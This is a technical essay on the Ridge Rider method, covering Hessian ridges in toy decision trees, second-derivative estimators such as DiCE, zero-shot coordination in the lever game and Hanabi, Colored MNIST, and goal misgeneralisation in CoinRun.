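The return has the same slope, 1.375, along both parameters, so gradient descent raises $x$ and $y$ equally, and the policy goes left more and more often. Repeating the run from the same point gives the same result. Parker-Holder and colleagues plotted this effect in their six-decision tree. Two gradient-descent runs from one starting point were indistinguishable, while two ridges led to different rewarded endings.

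The Hessian of the loss at the coin-flip policy is

$$\mathcal{H}=\begin{pmatrix}0&11/16\\11/16&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 0.69 and −0.69. The negative one belongs to the direction that raises $x$ and lowers $y$ by the same amount, or the reverse. Moving a distance $t$ either way along this ridge gives a return of

$$J=10-11s(1-s),\qquad s=\frac1{1+e^{-t/\sqrt2}},$$

which reaches 9.42 at $t=4$ and approaches 10. One way along the ridge leads to the ending on the left. The other leads right and then to the second 10, so a single ridge finds both solutions.

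Parker-Holder and colleagues found their starting point by maximising entropy, which gives the coin-flip policy in these trees. This policy is not an exact saddle point, because the options differ in expected reward. In the small tree, the ridge is at right angles to the gradient at this policy, so the descent guarantee of their first theorem doesn't apply. The ride still succeeds because the loss curves downward in both directions along the ridge.

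### Ridge Rider against simpler searches

Parker-Holder and colleagues generated 20 random trees at each of four depths: 4, 6, 8 and 10. They ran the exact version of Ridge Rider breadth-first for at most 100,000 iterations, keeping the six ridges with the most negative curvature at each branching point. Each step started large, and the program halved it, recomputing the eigenvectors each time, until one of them overlapped with the old ridge by at least 0.95. A ride ended when no step passed that test or when the policy stopped improving.

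Following six ridges in both directions gives at most twelve branches from the start, so finding many rewarded endings in a deep tree requires further branching. At the coin-flip policy, the probability of reaching a decision halves at every level, and the Hessian entry that links two decisions shrinks with the probability of reaching the lower one. Following the steepest ridges therefore tends to settle choices near the top of the tree.

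Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the rewarded endings, while gradient descent found at most 50% at any depth. The other comparisons remove or replace one part of the method at a time:

| Search | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from random starts | Whether ordinary restarts are enough | At most 50% |
| Gradient descent from Ridge Rider's start | Whether the starting point alone explains the variety | At most 50% |
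| Random directions from the same start | Whether any spread of directions would do | Poor |
| Random directions with the sign chosen to point uphill in reward, depth 12 | Whether random directions fail only because some reduce the return | Worse than Ridge Rider |
| Original eigenvectors, never updated, depth 12 | Whether the search has to track the ridge as it turns | Competitive with Ridge Rider |
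| Updated eigenvectors with a fixed step size | How much the adaptive step contributes | Worse than full Ridge Rider |
| Original eigenvectors with a fixed step size | Whether the initial directions are enough without either refinement | Worse again, but better than the first three searches |

In the main test, only Ridge Rider could adapt its step size, while gradient descent and the random directions used a fixed step of 0.1. The last row gives a fairer comparison, because there the most restricted version of Ridge Rider also used a step of 0.1. It still beat the other methods, so the adaptive step cannot explain all of Ridge Rider's lead.

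Ridge Rider had a second advantage in this comparison, because the baselines received the same number of steps but each Ridge Rider step takes far more computation. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 decisions, and Ridge Rider recomputes all the eigenvectors of a matrix of that size after every move and again each time it halves the step. Gradient descent could have made many more random restarts with the same computation. The experiment therefore shows that Ridge Rider finds more solutions per step, but not that it finds more for the same computation.

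The small tree makes the strong result for fixed eigenvectors less surprising. The signs of the eigenvector's entries determine which ending the policy reaches, and moving further in that fixed direction only makes each choice more definite. If the program continually re-estimates the ridge, it turns towards one of the two choices, and gradient descent settles the other at the end. Tabular trees test whether the initial eigenvectors point towards different solutions, but they are a weak test of following a ridge. On handwritten digits, however, accuracy depended on updating the eigenvector.

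A single random direction would also lead to some ending if the agent followed it far enough. It probably does badly because, as on handwritten digits, it spreads over too many parameters. At depth 10, only ten of the 1,023 decisions lie on the path to any one ending, so the policy takes a long time to commit to a path, which may then end at −1.

### Curvature from sampled episodes

An agent rarely knows its environment as a formula. It has to estimate the return and its derivatives from episodes it has played. For an episode with total reward $R$, let $\ell$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's choices. The standard estimate of the gradient rests on the identity

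$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\ell].$$

Software usually obtains this by differentiating $R\,\ell$ with $R$ held fixed. Differentiating the same expression again gives $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla^2\ell]$, which is wrong. The correct second derivative is

$$\nabla^2J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}+\nabla^2\ell)\big].$$

The shortcut omits the first term, which accounts for how changing the parameters also changes how often each episode occurs. Suppose an agent faces a single choice between rewards of 10 and −1 and currently chooses the 10 a quarter of the time. The true curvature of its loss is −1.03, but the shortcut gives +0.33, so Ridge Rider would find no ridge.

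Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, fixed this with an operator that they call MagicBox:

$$\square=\exp\big(\ell-\bot(\ell)\big).$$

The symbol $\bot$ instructs the software to treat what follows as a constant when it differentiates. The operator always has the value $e^0=1$, so it leaves the estimated return unchanged, but its derivative is $\square\,\nabla\ell$. Multiplying each reward by the operator for all the choices made up to that point gives

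$$J_\square=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\square(a_{\le t})\,r_t,$$

where $a_{\le t}$ stands for the actions up to step $t$. Differentiating once produces the usual gradient estimate, and differentiating twice produces both terms of the second derivative. Foerster and colleagues prove that this works for derivatives of every order.

They also examined an older method, which constructs a new surrogate loss before each differentiation. It gives the wrong second derivative when the reward itself depends on the parameters. In their toy example, it gives −2 instead of −4. The rewards in the trees are fixed, so this error wouldn't arise there, but it can when an algorithm adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

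DiCE is correct on average, but its estimates can be very noisy. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, reduced the noise by replacing the raw rewards with advantages. The advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Their objective is

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\square(a_{\le t})-\square(a_{<t})\big)A(s_t,a_t).$$

Computing advantages requires a value function, which is a learned prediction of future reward. An inaccurate value function biases the derivatives. Farquhar and colleagues also add a setting $\lambda$ that reduces the influence of earlier actions on the second derivatives. Every earlier action counts fully when $\lambda=1$, while each action counts alone when $\lambda=0$, which lowers the noise but biases the result even if the advantages are perfect.

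That bias could be serious for Ridge Rider. In the two-decision tree, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero at the coin-flip policy, and the ridge comes entirely from the entry that links the first choice to the second. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes that entry and leaves a matrix of zeros.

Parker-Holder and colleagues used Loaded DiCE to repeat the tree test without giving the algorithm the formula for the return. The agent played episodes and estimated the loss from 100 samples. Ridge Rider alternated between a step along the ridge and an update of the value function. The baseline was an ordinary actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. It used the same Loaded DiCE loss for its policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which concerns agents that take account of each other's learning, also uses Loaded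 DiCE in all its sampled-play experiments.

In tests on ten random trees per depth, Ridge Rider found significantly more rewarded endings than the baseline at depths 4 and 6, and also did better on larger trees. Parker-Holder and colleagues caution that these results are "only indicative" of performance at larger scale because this is a toy problem.

Sampling quickly gets harder as trees get deeper. A coin-flip policy reaches a given ending at depth 4 once in 16 episodes on average, so a batch of 100 episodes almost always includes it. At depth 6, about one batch in five contains no visit to a given ending. At depth 10, about nine in ten contain none, so most batches give no direct information about that ending.

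Random error in the estimated Hessian can also look like a ridge. Even if every entry of the estimate is right on average, its most negative eigenvalue is on average at least as negative as the true one. This problem is specific to Ridge Rider because the method selects the eigenvectors whose curvature appears most negative.

### Which directions larger policies reveal

Ridge Rider's reinforcement-learning results cover only tabular policies. Two later papers estimate curvature in the neural networks used in modern reinforcement learning, but neither builds on Ridge Rider or looks for several solutions.

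*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* covers twelve simulated control tasks and two popular algorithms. PPO learns only from data that its current policy has just collected, while SAC also reuses older data. To measure how much of the gradient $g$ lies in the 100 sharpest directions, the study computed

$$S=\frac{\|P g\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $P$ projects onto those 100 directions. The PPO policies had around 5,000 parameters, so 100 random directions would capture about 2% of the gradient on average. The high-curvature directions captured much more, though the amount varied with the task and the stage of training.

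This took little data, which is encouraging for Ridge Rider. The most precise PPO estimates used a million samples, but a Hessian estimated from 2,048, the number PPO collects by default before an update, still captured a considerable part of the gradient. The space also changed slowly enough that directions from step 100,000 overlapped considerably with those from step 500,000, so an algorithm might not need to recompute everything after each update.

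But these upward-curving directions need not point along a ridge, so a high value of $S$ is no evidence that a search has found one. In the two-decision tree, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue raises $x$ and $y$ together, at right angles to the ridge. The gradient at the coin-flip policy lies entirely along this eigenvector, so $S$ equals 1 with that eigenvector alone.

The study computed its eigenvectors with the Lanczos method, which can also find the most negative eigenvalues, so someone could repeat the measurement at that end of the spectrum. Capturing a subspace would still not be enough for Ridge Rider, which has to track one particular eigenvector from step to step, because the 100 eigenvectors can rotate among themselves without changing the space they span. A useful first experiment would estimate the most negative eigenvectors of a near-uniform neural policy from two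 independent batches and check whether they agree.

PPO's loss weights each action by its advantage separately. At the parameters that collected the data, its second derivatives match those of Loaded DiCE with $\lambda=0$, so they leave out the link between earlier and later choices that created the ridge in the small tree. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the Hessian of its training loss would not simply vanish, but it can still differ from the Hessian of the return.

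*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes EQUIP, a method that uses downward curvature. EQUIP finds the eigenvectors within its space of at most 32 recent gradients, then changes their weights in the next gradient so that upward and downward curvature roughly balance. The weights stay between one third and three, and EQUIP refreshes the curvature estimate every 64 policy updates. The step remains close to the original gradient, and training still produces one policy.

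SAC with EQUIP had the highest average return over the first 300,000 interactions on all six simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per task. It beat plain SAC by about 34% on a two-legged walking task and by 1% to 8% on the other five. So occasional, low-dimensional estimates of curvature can be useful during deep reinforcement learning.

Past gradients are unlikely to supply the ridges that gradient descent does not follow. In the two-decision tree, every exact gradient from the coin-flip start points in the same direction, so a space built from past gradients never contains the ridge. In a real network, sampling noise would add other directions, but nothing in EQUIP would favour the missing ridges. EQUIP also holds the critic fixed when it computes curvature, which leaves out how a change in the policy alters the value of later states.

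No one has therefore yet shown that Ridge Rider can estimate the most negative curvature of a deep policy's return and reliably follow one eigenvector through the noise. Parker-Holder and colleagues list noise and the difficulty of robust tracking among the obstacles to larger problems. Later results suggest that parts of the task may be computationally feasible, but they don't establish whether the required ridges are stable enough to follow.

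### What counting endings leaves out

The percentage of rewarded endings found is a clear measure because the experimenter can list every solution in advance. Most problems have no such list, so researchers have to compare the policies' behaviour instead.

Even in a tree, finding a high percentage of the rewarded endings doesn't guarantee that the set contains a policy the designer wants. Suppose only one of the endings with a training reward of 10 is good under the true reward. If a search finds 90% of these endings and is equally likely to miss any one, the good ending has a 90% chance of being in the set. But the misses are probably not random. A search that keeps the six steepest ridges is more likely to miss endings behind gentler ones, and Parker-Holder and colleagues proposed Ridge Rider because the desired solution is often harder to find.

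Like any search that keeps only high scorers, Ridge Rider would also tend to discard an ending that gives a reward of −1 in training but is good under the true reward, so it could score 100% without keeping any good policies.

Counting endings also ignores what a policy would do if something pushed it off its usual path. In the two-decision tree, the ridge that leads left also lowers $q$, so the policy learns to choose −1 at the second decision. Gradient descent raises $p$ and $q$ together. If both policies have reached a return of 9.42 and a disturbance forces the agent right at the first decision, the gradient-descent policy earns about 7.5 on average and the ridge policy about −0.4. Ridge Rider finds both endings and gradient descent only one, but the gradient-descent policy copes better with this disturbance than the ridge policy that goes to the same ending.

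Parker-Holder and colleagues gave robustness to disturbances as one reason to want several policies with equal reward, but the tree experiments did not measure it. The experiments also had no second reward for choosing among the finished policies. A simple extension would assign each ending a true value not used in the search, let the designer inspect a limited number of policies, and record the true value of the one chosen.

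## The lever game: coordinating with an unknown partner

The lever game is a small coordination game in which the policy the designer wants has a lower training score than the alternatives. Unlike the decision trees, the game has a second measure for choosing among the finished policies.

Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. In the version that Parker-Holder and colleagues used, seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. The goal is zero-shot coordination, which means succeeding with a stranger at the first attempt. The players may agree on a training method beforehand, but each has to run it alone. They have no shared names for the levers, so they can't agree on "the third from the left".

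Since a player can't train with the stranger, the usual substitute is self-play, where one training run controls both players and maximises

$$J=\sum_i r_i\,p_i\,q_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the payoff of lever $i$ and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two players choose it. The best self-play policy always picks one particular lever that pays 1. Nothing distinguishes the seven, so separate runs settle on different ones.

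| Lever type | Payoff in self-play | Chance that two separate runs match | Expected payoff with a stranger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven that pay 1 | 1.0 | 1/7 | 0.14 |
| Two that pay 0.8 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| One that pays 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Self-play therefore ranks the three types in the reverse of the order that matters for coordinating with an unknown partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced the original game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), with nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9. They note that the 0.9 lever is the only one self-play would never choose.

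The 0.6 lever is the right choice only if the stranger reasons the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the original game, where the best response to a population of ordinary self-play agents is to pick at random among the levers with a reward of 1. In Parker-Holder and colleagues' version, a player who chose the 0.6 lever would get no reward with such partners.

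### Why equivalent levers have equal eigenvalues

Ridge Rider starts from a policy that treats equivalent levers alike. The following calculation is an illustration and assumes that each player has a separate table of ten softmax parameters. The gradient is zero when every lever is worth the same to a player, which happens when both players choose lever $i$ with probability proportional to $1/r_i$. That gives about 0.090 for each lever that pays 1, 0.112 for each that pays 0.8 and 0.149 for the one that pays 0.6. At this saddle, the loss has nine directions of negative curvature:

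| Eigenvalue | Number of ridges | Main change along the ridge |
|---:|---:|---|
| −0.0127 | 1 | The 0.6 lever against all the others |
| −0.0100 | 1 | One 0.8 lever against the other |
| −0.0095 | 1 | Both 0.8 levers against the seven that pay 1 |
| −0.0080 | 6 | Some levers that pay 1 against others that pay 1 |

The last eigenvalue repeats because swapping two equivalent levers leaves the starting policy and the loss unchanged, and so leaves the Hessian unchanged. If a vector is an eigenvector, swapping its entries for those levers therefore gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

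Parker-Holder and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a model has $d$ parameters, including $N$ interchangeable sets of $m$ parameters each, and the current point stays the same under every permutation of those sets. The Hessian then has at most

$$d-m(N-2)$$

distinct eigenvalues. The lever game has 20 parameters and seven interchangeable sets of two (one parameter per player), so the limit is 10. The calculation gives nine, counting the positive eigenvalues and zero.

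When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, both their order and the choice of eigenvectors are arbitrary, because any linear combination of them has the same eigenvalue. Following "the fifth ridge" therefore leads to different levers in different runs. The ridge for the 0.6 lever has a unique eigenvalue, so every run finds the same ridge.

However, a unique eigenvalue is not enough to ensure that two runs coordinate. The two 0.8 levers share a ridge with a unique eigenvalue, but opposite directions along it lead to different levers, so two runs can follow the same ridge and still disagree half the time. This is why the formula gives no reduction when $N=2$. Choosing which side of the road to drive on has the same structure, so repeated eigenvalues would not reveal that symmetry.

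### Selecting a ridge by cross-play

Cross-play is the score that policies from separate training runs obtain together. For two runs $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\mathrm{XP}(a,b)=\tfrac12\big(J(\pi_1^a,\pi_2^b)+J(\pi_1^b,\pi_2^a)\big),$$

where $\pi_1^a$ is the policy that run $a$ learned for player 1. Before meeting the stranger, each player runs Ridge Rider several times and, for each fingerprint, averages the cross-play between the resulting policies. The player then uses a policy from the fingerprint with the highest average. Cross-play is thus the selection signal.

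Each ridge has two directions, and the algorithm keeps the one with the higher self-play score. This is safe for the 0.6 lever, because no policy that treats equivalent levers alike can earn more than 0.6. The scores tie on the ridge between the two 0.8 levers, so the algorithm chooses a direction at random.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the scheme with the exact version of Ridge Rider, using 25 runs and repeating the test five times. The steepest ridge led to perfect coordination on the 0.6 lever, earning an average of 0.6. Two other ridges gave partial coordination on the 0.8 levers, and the rest did poorly. Pacchiano and colleagues describe the two ridges after the first as 50–50 bets on the 0.8 levers, which fits the calculation above, although the paper lists them as the third and seventh.

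The 0.6 lever need not come first. By the same calculation, its ridge is the gentlest of the nine at the policy that chooses all ten levers equally often. But each player compares all the ridges before choosing, so two players who start from slightly different symmetric policies could still both arrive at the 0.6 lever.

The number of runs matters more. The published pseudocode includes each run's score with itself in the average. With 25 runs, this raises the expected average for the 0.8 levers only from 0.40 to about 0.42, but with two runs the expected average rises to 0.60, the same as for the best lever. Two runs would also agree on the same 0.8 lever half the time, and the player would then choose it.

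### When the eigenvalues mislead

The experiment used exact derivatives of a known payoff table. If the players had to estimate the Hessian from played rounds, random error would split the equal eigenvalues. In the calculation above, the repeated eigenvalue differs from the nearest other eigenvalue by 0.0014. With 100 rounds, the standard error of a single relevant entry of the Hessian is about 0.007, five times that gap. Reducing the error to the size of the gap would take roughly 2,600 rounds, even though each player makes only one decision per round.

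Errors that split a group of equal eigenvalues do little harm by themselves if they are independent, because the order within the group was random anyway. They do more harm when they also change a unique ridge's place in the order. If the 0.6 lever is on the first ridge in one run and the fourth in another, the same fingerprint leads to different levers in different runs, and its average cross-play score falls.

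Errors shared by all of a player's runs would be worse. If the runs reuse the same sampled rounds, they may all break the tie in favour of the same lever. That lever's average cross-play score could then approach 1, so the player would choose it and usually fail to coordinate with the stranger. Cross-play is informative only if the test runs differ from each other as much as the stranger's run will differ from them.

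By the theorem, symmetry produces equal eigenvalues (when $N>2$), but eigenvalues can also be equal by accident. If two unrelated solutions happened to have the same curvature, their order would vary between runs, and cross-play would make a usable solution look arbitrary. One possible check is to compute the eigenvalues at several starting points that respect the symmetries. An accidental match would usually disappear, while a match forced by symmetry would remain. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not test this.

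Neural networks complicate this further, because swapping two hidden units doesn't change what the network computes. At a symmetric starting point, this also produces repeated eigenvalues, but they reflect the network's internal layout and are unrelated to the choices a partner would need to match.

### Training for relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues attack the problem from the other side with Other-Play, which requires the designer to list the symmetries. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, Other-Play maximises

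$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2)\big).$$

In each Other-Play training episode, the players see the same game under different random labels. A policy that always picks one of the seven levers earns 1/7 on average, while the 0.6 lever still earns 0.6, so ordinary reward maximisation now leads to the 0.6 lever. Other-Play trains directly for a quantity that Ridge Rider leaves for the selection stage.

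This also scales to much larger problems. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to communicate through a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25, and relabelling the colours does not change the game. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents per method, with four network architectures and three random seeds each:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
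|---|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the failure is hard to detect from the training objective. Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, but it suggests that cross-play between programs gives some indication of how well an agent will play with people.

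In its basic form, Other-Play still leaves a gap of more than eight points. Treutlein and colleagues point out that several policies can maximise the Other-Play objective and still be incompatible with each other, so poor optimisation may not be the cause. They prove that an agreed tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but argue that it defeats the purpose, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary conventions. They propose that players share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. Ridge Rider has the same problem if two fingerprints have equally good cross-play, since small errors could lead the two players to choose different ones.

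### Later work on Hanabi and similar games

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) remove the need to list the symmetries. They use gradient-based optimisation to find relabellings that turn good policies into other policies with the same expected return, then train with Other-Play using these relabellings. They believe theirs is the first symmetry-based method to improve zero-shot coordination without knowing the symmetries or the dynamics in advance. Ridge Rider did not need the symmetries either, but its lever experiment used the full payoff table.

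A much simpler change has since produced better Hanabi scores. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained standard PPO with an unusually large bonus for random behaviour, then had each trained agent always take its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the self-play score only from 24.51 to 24.48 but raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, above the previous best of 24.30. These agents differed only in their random seeds, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who also varied the architecture.

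Forkel and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies and exact gradients, a large enough bonus leads every starting point to the same policy, which treats equivalent actions alike. That policy can still be poor. In one of their toy games, a player can give up 8 points to show a partner which pet is behind a door, after which a correct guess earns 10. Under the best symmetric policy, the player makes this trade, but the bonus makes the partner's guesses so unreliable that the player learns to take a guaranteed 1 point instead.

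The same recipe would fail in the lever game. With a large entropy bonus, both players stay close to random, and when a partner is about equally likely to pull any lever, the levers that pay 1 have the highest expected payoff. When the players then switch to their most probable action, each pulls one of those seven levers, and the expected payoff with a stranger is again 1/7. So the method with the best Hanabi score of these would do worse than Ridge Rider, which solved the lever game.

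Most of this evidence depends on cross-play between agents trained with different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this test is too easy in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, using 22 variants of the code, and kept the 11 variants whose agents played well in self-play. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, so differences in the code hardly affected the score. They tested only one method in one game.

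Differences in the training method matter much more. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired agents with partners trained by other methods, and in one of its test games scores fell sharply for every method except the paper's own. A high cross-play score therefore shows mainly that agents can work with partners trained in the same way.

Other recent work gives agents more varied training. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes training in many environments and training with populations of diverse partners as major approaches, alongside Other-Play and methods that reason about hidden information. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied environments with diverse partners. Hu and colleagues had tried training with populations in Hanabi without success.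 They point out that this approach would necessarily fail in the lever game, because adding self-play partners only adds players who choose levers with a reward of 1.

None of these later methods appears to use eigenvectors of the Hessian, even though Jakob Foerster, one of Ridge Rider's authors, co-wrote several of the papers. Parker-Holder and colleagues cite Hanabi as a motivation but report no experiment on it, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have published an attempt to run Ridge Rider on the game. Doing so would require estimating the Hessian of a large network from sampled games, where a score depends on dozens of moves by each player.

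## Coloured digits and CoinRun: choosing between goals that fit the training data

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the labels well during training and badly afterwards. Parker-Holder and colleagues used it to test whether an extension of Ridge Rider could lead a network to the shape of the digit instead. Each image first gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and a random quarter of these labels are then flipped. The colour, red or green, follows the final label, but its reliability differs between the sets:

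| Set | Images | Colour matches label | Digit matches label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First training set | 25,000 | 80% | 75% |
| Second training set | 25,000 | 90% | 75% |
| Test set | 10,000 | 10% | 75% |

A network that uses only colour scores 85% on the combined training images and 10% on the test images. A network that uses only the digit scores 75% on both. As in the lever game, the solution the designer wants scores lower in training than the alternative.

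| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training on the combined images | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider, extended version | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training relies almost entirely on colour. Its accuracy of 87.4% is higher than the 85% that colour can explain, so the network must also have memorised some of the random label flips. Invariant risk minimisation is a specialised method that penalises the gradient in each training set to favour cues that work equally well in all of them.

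### A ridge that both training sets share

The extended Ridge Rider looks for a direction that is a ridge in both training sets, with the same curvature:

$$\mathcal{H}_1e=\lambda e,\qquad\mathcal{H}_2e=\lambda e,\qquad\lambda<0,$$

where $\mathcal{H}_1$ and $\mathcal{H}_2$ are the Hessians of the loss on the two sets.

A calculation not taken from the paper shows why this should favour the digit. Suppose each cue $x$, which is 1 or −1, has its own pair of weights, $a$ and $u$, and contributes $a\,u\,x$ to the output. With the standard logistic loss and all weights at zero, the curvature along a cue's ridge is $-m/2$, where $m$ is the fraction of examples in which the cue matches the label minus the fraction in which it contradicts it.

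| Cue | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour | −0.30 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Digit | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In both training sets, using colour reduces the loss faster than using the digit, so gradient descent learns to use colour. Moving in the same direction increases the loss on the test set. Only the direction for the digit has the same curvature in all three sets.

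Real networks don't keep the cues apart so neatly. If both cues feed the same hidden unit, the ridge mixes digit and colour in the ratio 5 to 6 in the first set and 5 to 8 in the second, so the two sets no longer share a ridge. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that a shared eigenvector typically doesn't exist for raw images. They therefore split the network into a first part that turns images into features and a second part that classifies them, and look for the ridge only among the parameters of the second part. To find it, they minimise

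$$\sum_{i=1,2}\Big(-\beta_1C(\mathcal{H}_ie,e)-\beta_2\,e^{\top}\mathcal{H}_ie+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_i\Big)+\frac{|e^{\top}(\mathcal{H}_1-\mathcal{H}_2)e|}{\|e\|^2},$$

where $C$ is the correlation between two vectors, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on set $i$, and the $\beta$s are adjustable weights. The terms are meant to make $e$ an eigenvector of both Hessians, encourage downward curvature, keep the loss low and make the two curvatures equal. (With positive weights, the first two terms as printed would reward upward curvature, so the signs in the working code presumably differ.) A second loss compares the two Hessians along random directions, which pushes the feature part to make them agree more generally.

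The program trains the features and $e$ on these losses, then moves the classifier one step along $-e$, and repeats. Over 30 runs, accuracy peaked after nine classifier steps, and the table shows the peak values.

The result is clearly better than ordinary training, but modest. Ridge Rider scores 8.4 points above chance on the test set, compared with 15.7 for invariant risk minimisation, though Pacchiano and colleagues call the result "not too far" from that specialised method. Ridge Rider's accuracy also falls seven points from training to test, as it would for a network that followed colour on about one image in ten. A network that used only the digit would show no drop. Gradient descent trains the features to make the Hessians match, so some of the benefit may come from the matching and not from the ridge. The reported comparisons don't separate the two.

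This version of Ridge Rider also doesn't test the two-step hedge, because it follows one shared ridge and returns one network, leaving nothing to select. The method can reject colour only because it is told which training set each image came from. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both sets, the colour ridge would have been just as consistent as the digit ridge, and steeper. In the small calculation, ordinary Ridge Rider would still find the digit on its second ridge, and a few test images with reversed colours would show that it was the better choice. Selecting between the two ridges in this way would have tested the original idea more directly.

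### CoinRun: "get the coin" or "go right"

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level, has to avoid lava and monsters, and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the level's only coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every level, so training on more such levels can't separate the two goals.

When the coin moves, an agent may keep playing competently but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike in the boat race, where the reward itself was wrong, the reward here is right on every training level, but more than one goal is consistent with it.

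In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with agents that used the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

ACE constructs alternative goals from unlabelled experience. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrives at these candidates.

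Choosing between the two candidate rewards took one bit of human feedback. ACE could show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person would pick the image with the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
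|---|---:|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beats a program that only moves right. On one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the averages, since an agent can also get more coins by surviving longer.

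Armstrong and colleagues describe the improvement as more than fourfold, comparing the two agents' gains over the rightward program (16.2 points against 3.6). The share of levels won rose from 59% to 72%. The paper doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining failures come from the wrong goal or from a lack of skill. The ACE agent also practised on the new levels, while the standard agent did not. A useful control would have been a standard agent given the same practice and rewarded for going right.

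The prudent agent achieved half of the improvement over the standard agent without any human choice. Averaging works reasonably well here because an agent can often pick up the coin and still reach the right-hand end. It would help less if pursuing one goal meant giving up the other.

With ACE, a person chooses between rewards, whereas with Ridge Rider the designer chooses between finished policies. Choosing a reward first avoids training a policy for every candidate, but the agent then optimises a learned proxy. It could in principle find images that score highly without containing a coin. The 71.70% counts real coins, so this can't have happened on most levels, but a designer who could not measure the true reward would be unable to check.

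### How many checks a choice needs

Two pictures were enough to separate the goals in CoinRun. When candidates differ less visibly, the designer has to test them, and the error bound for finite sets of candidates shows how many tests are enough. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that one solution's measured average $\hat s$ over $n$ independent cases, each scored between 0 and 1, is far from its real average $s$:

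$$P\big(|\hat s-s|>\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $k$ solutions, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 20 solutions and $\delta=0.05$, cutting the cases from 1,000 to 100 raises the margin from about 0.058 to 0.18. The solution with the best measured score can be worse than the truly best one by up to twice the margin, because one score may be too high and the other too low. With 100 cases, that difference can be as large as 0.37, which is too large for many purposes.

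Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the same argument to ask how many labelled cases a designer needs. If the best candidate beats the second best by $\Delta$, the designer will choose it with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$n=\frac{2\ln(2k/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

cases.

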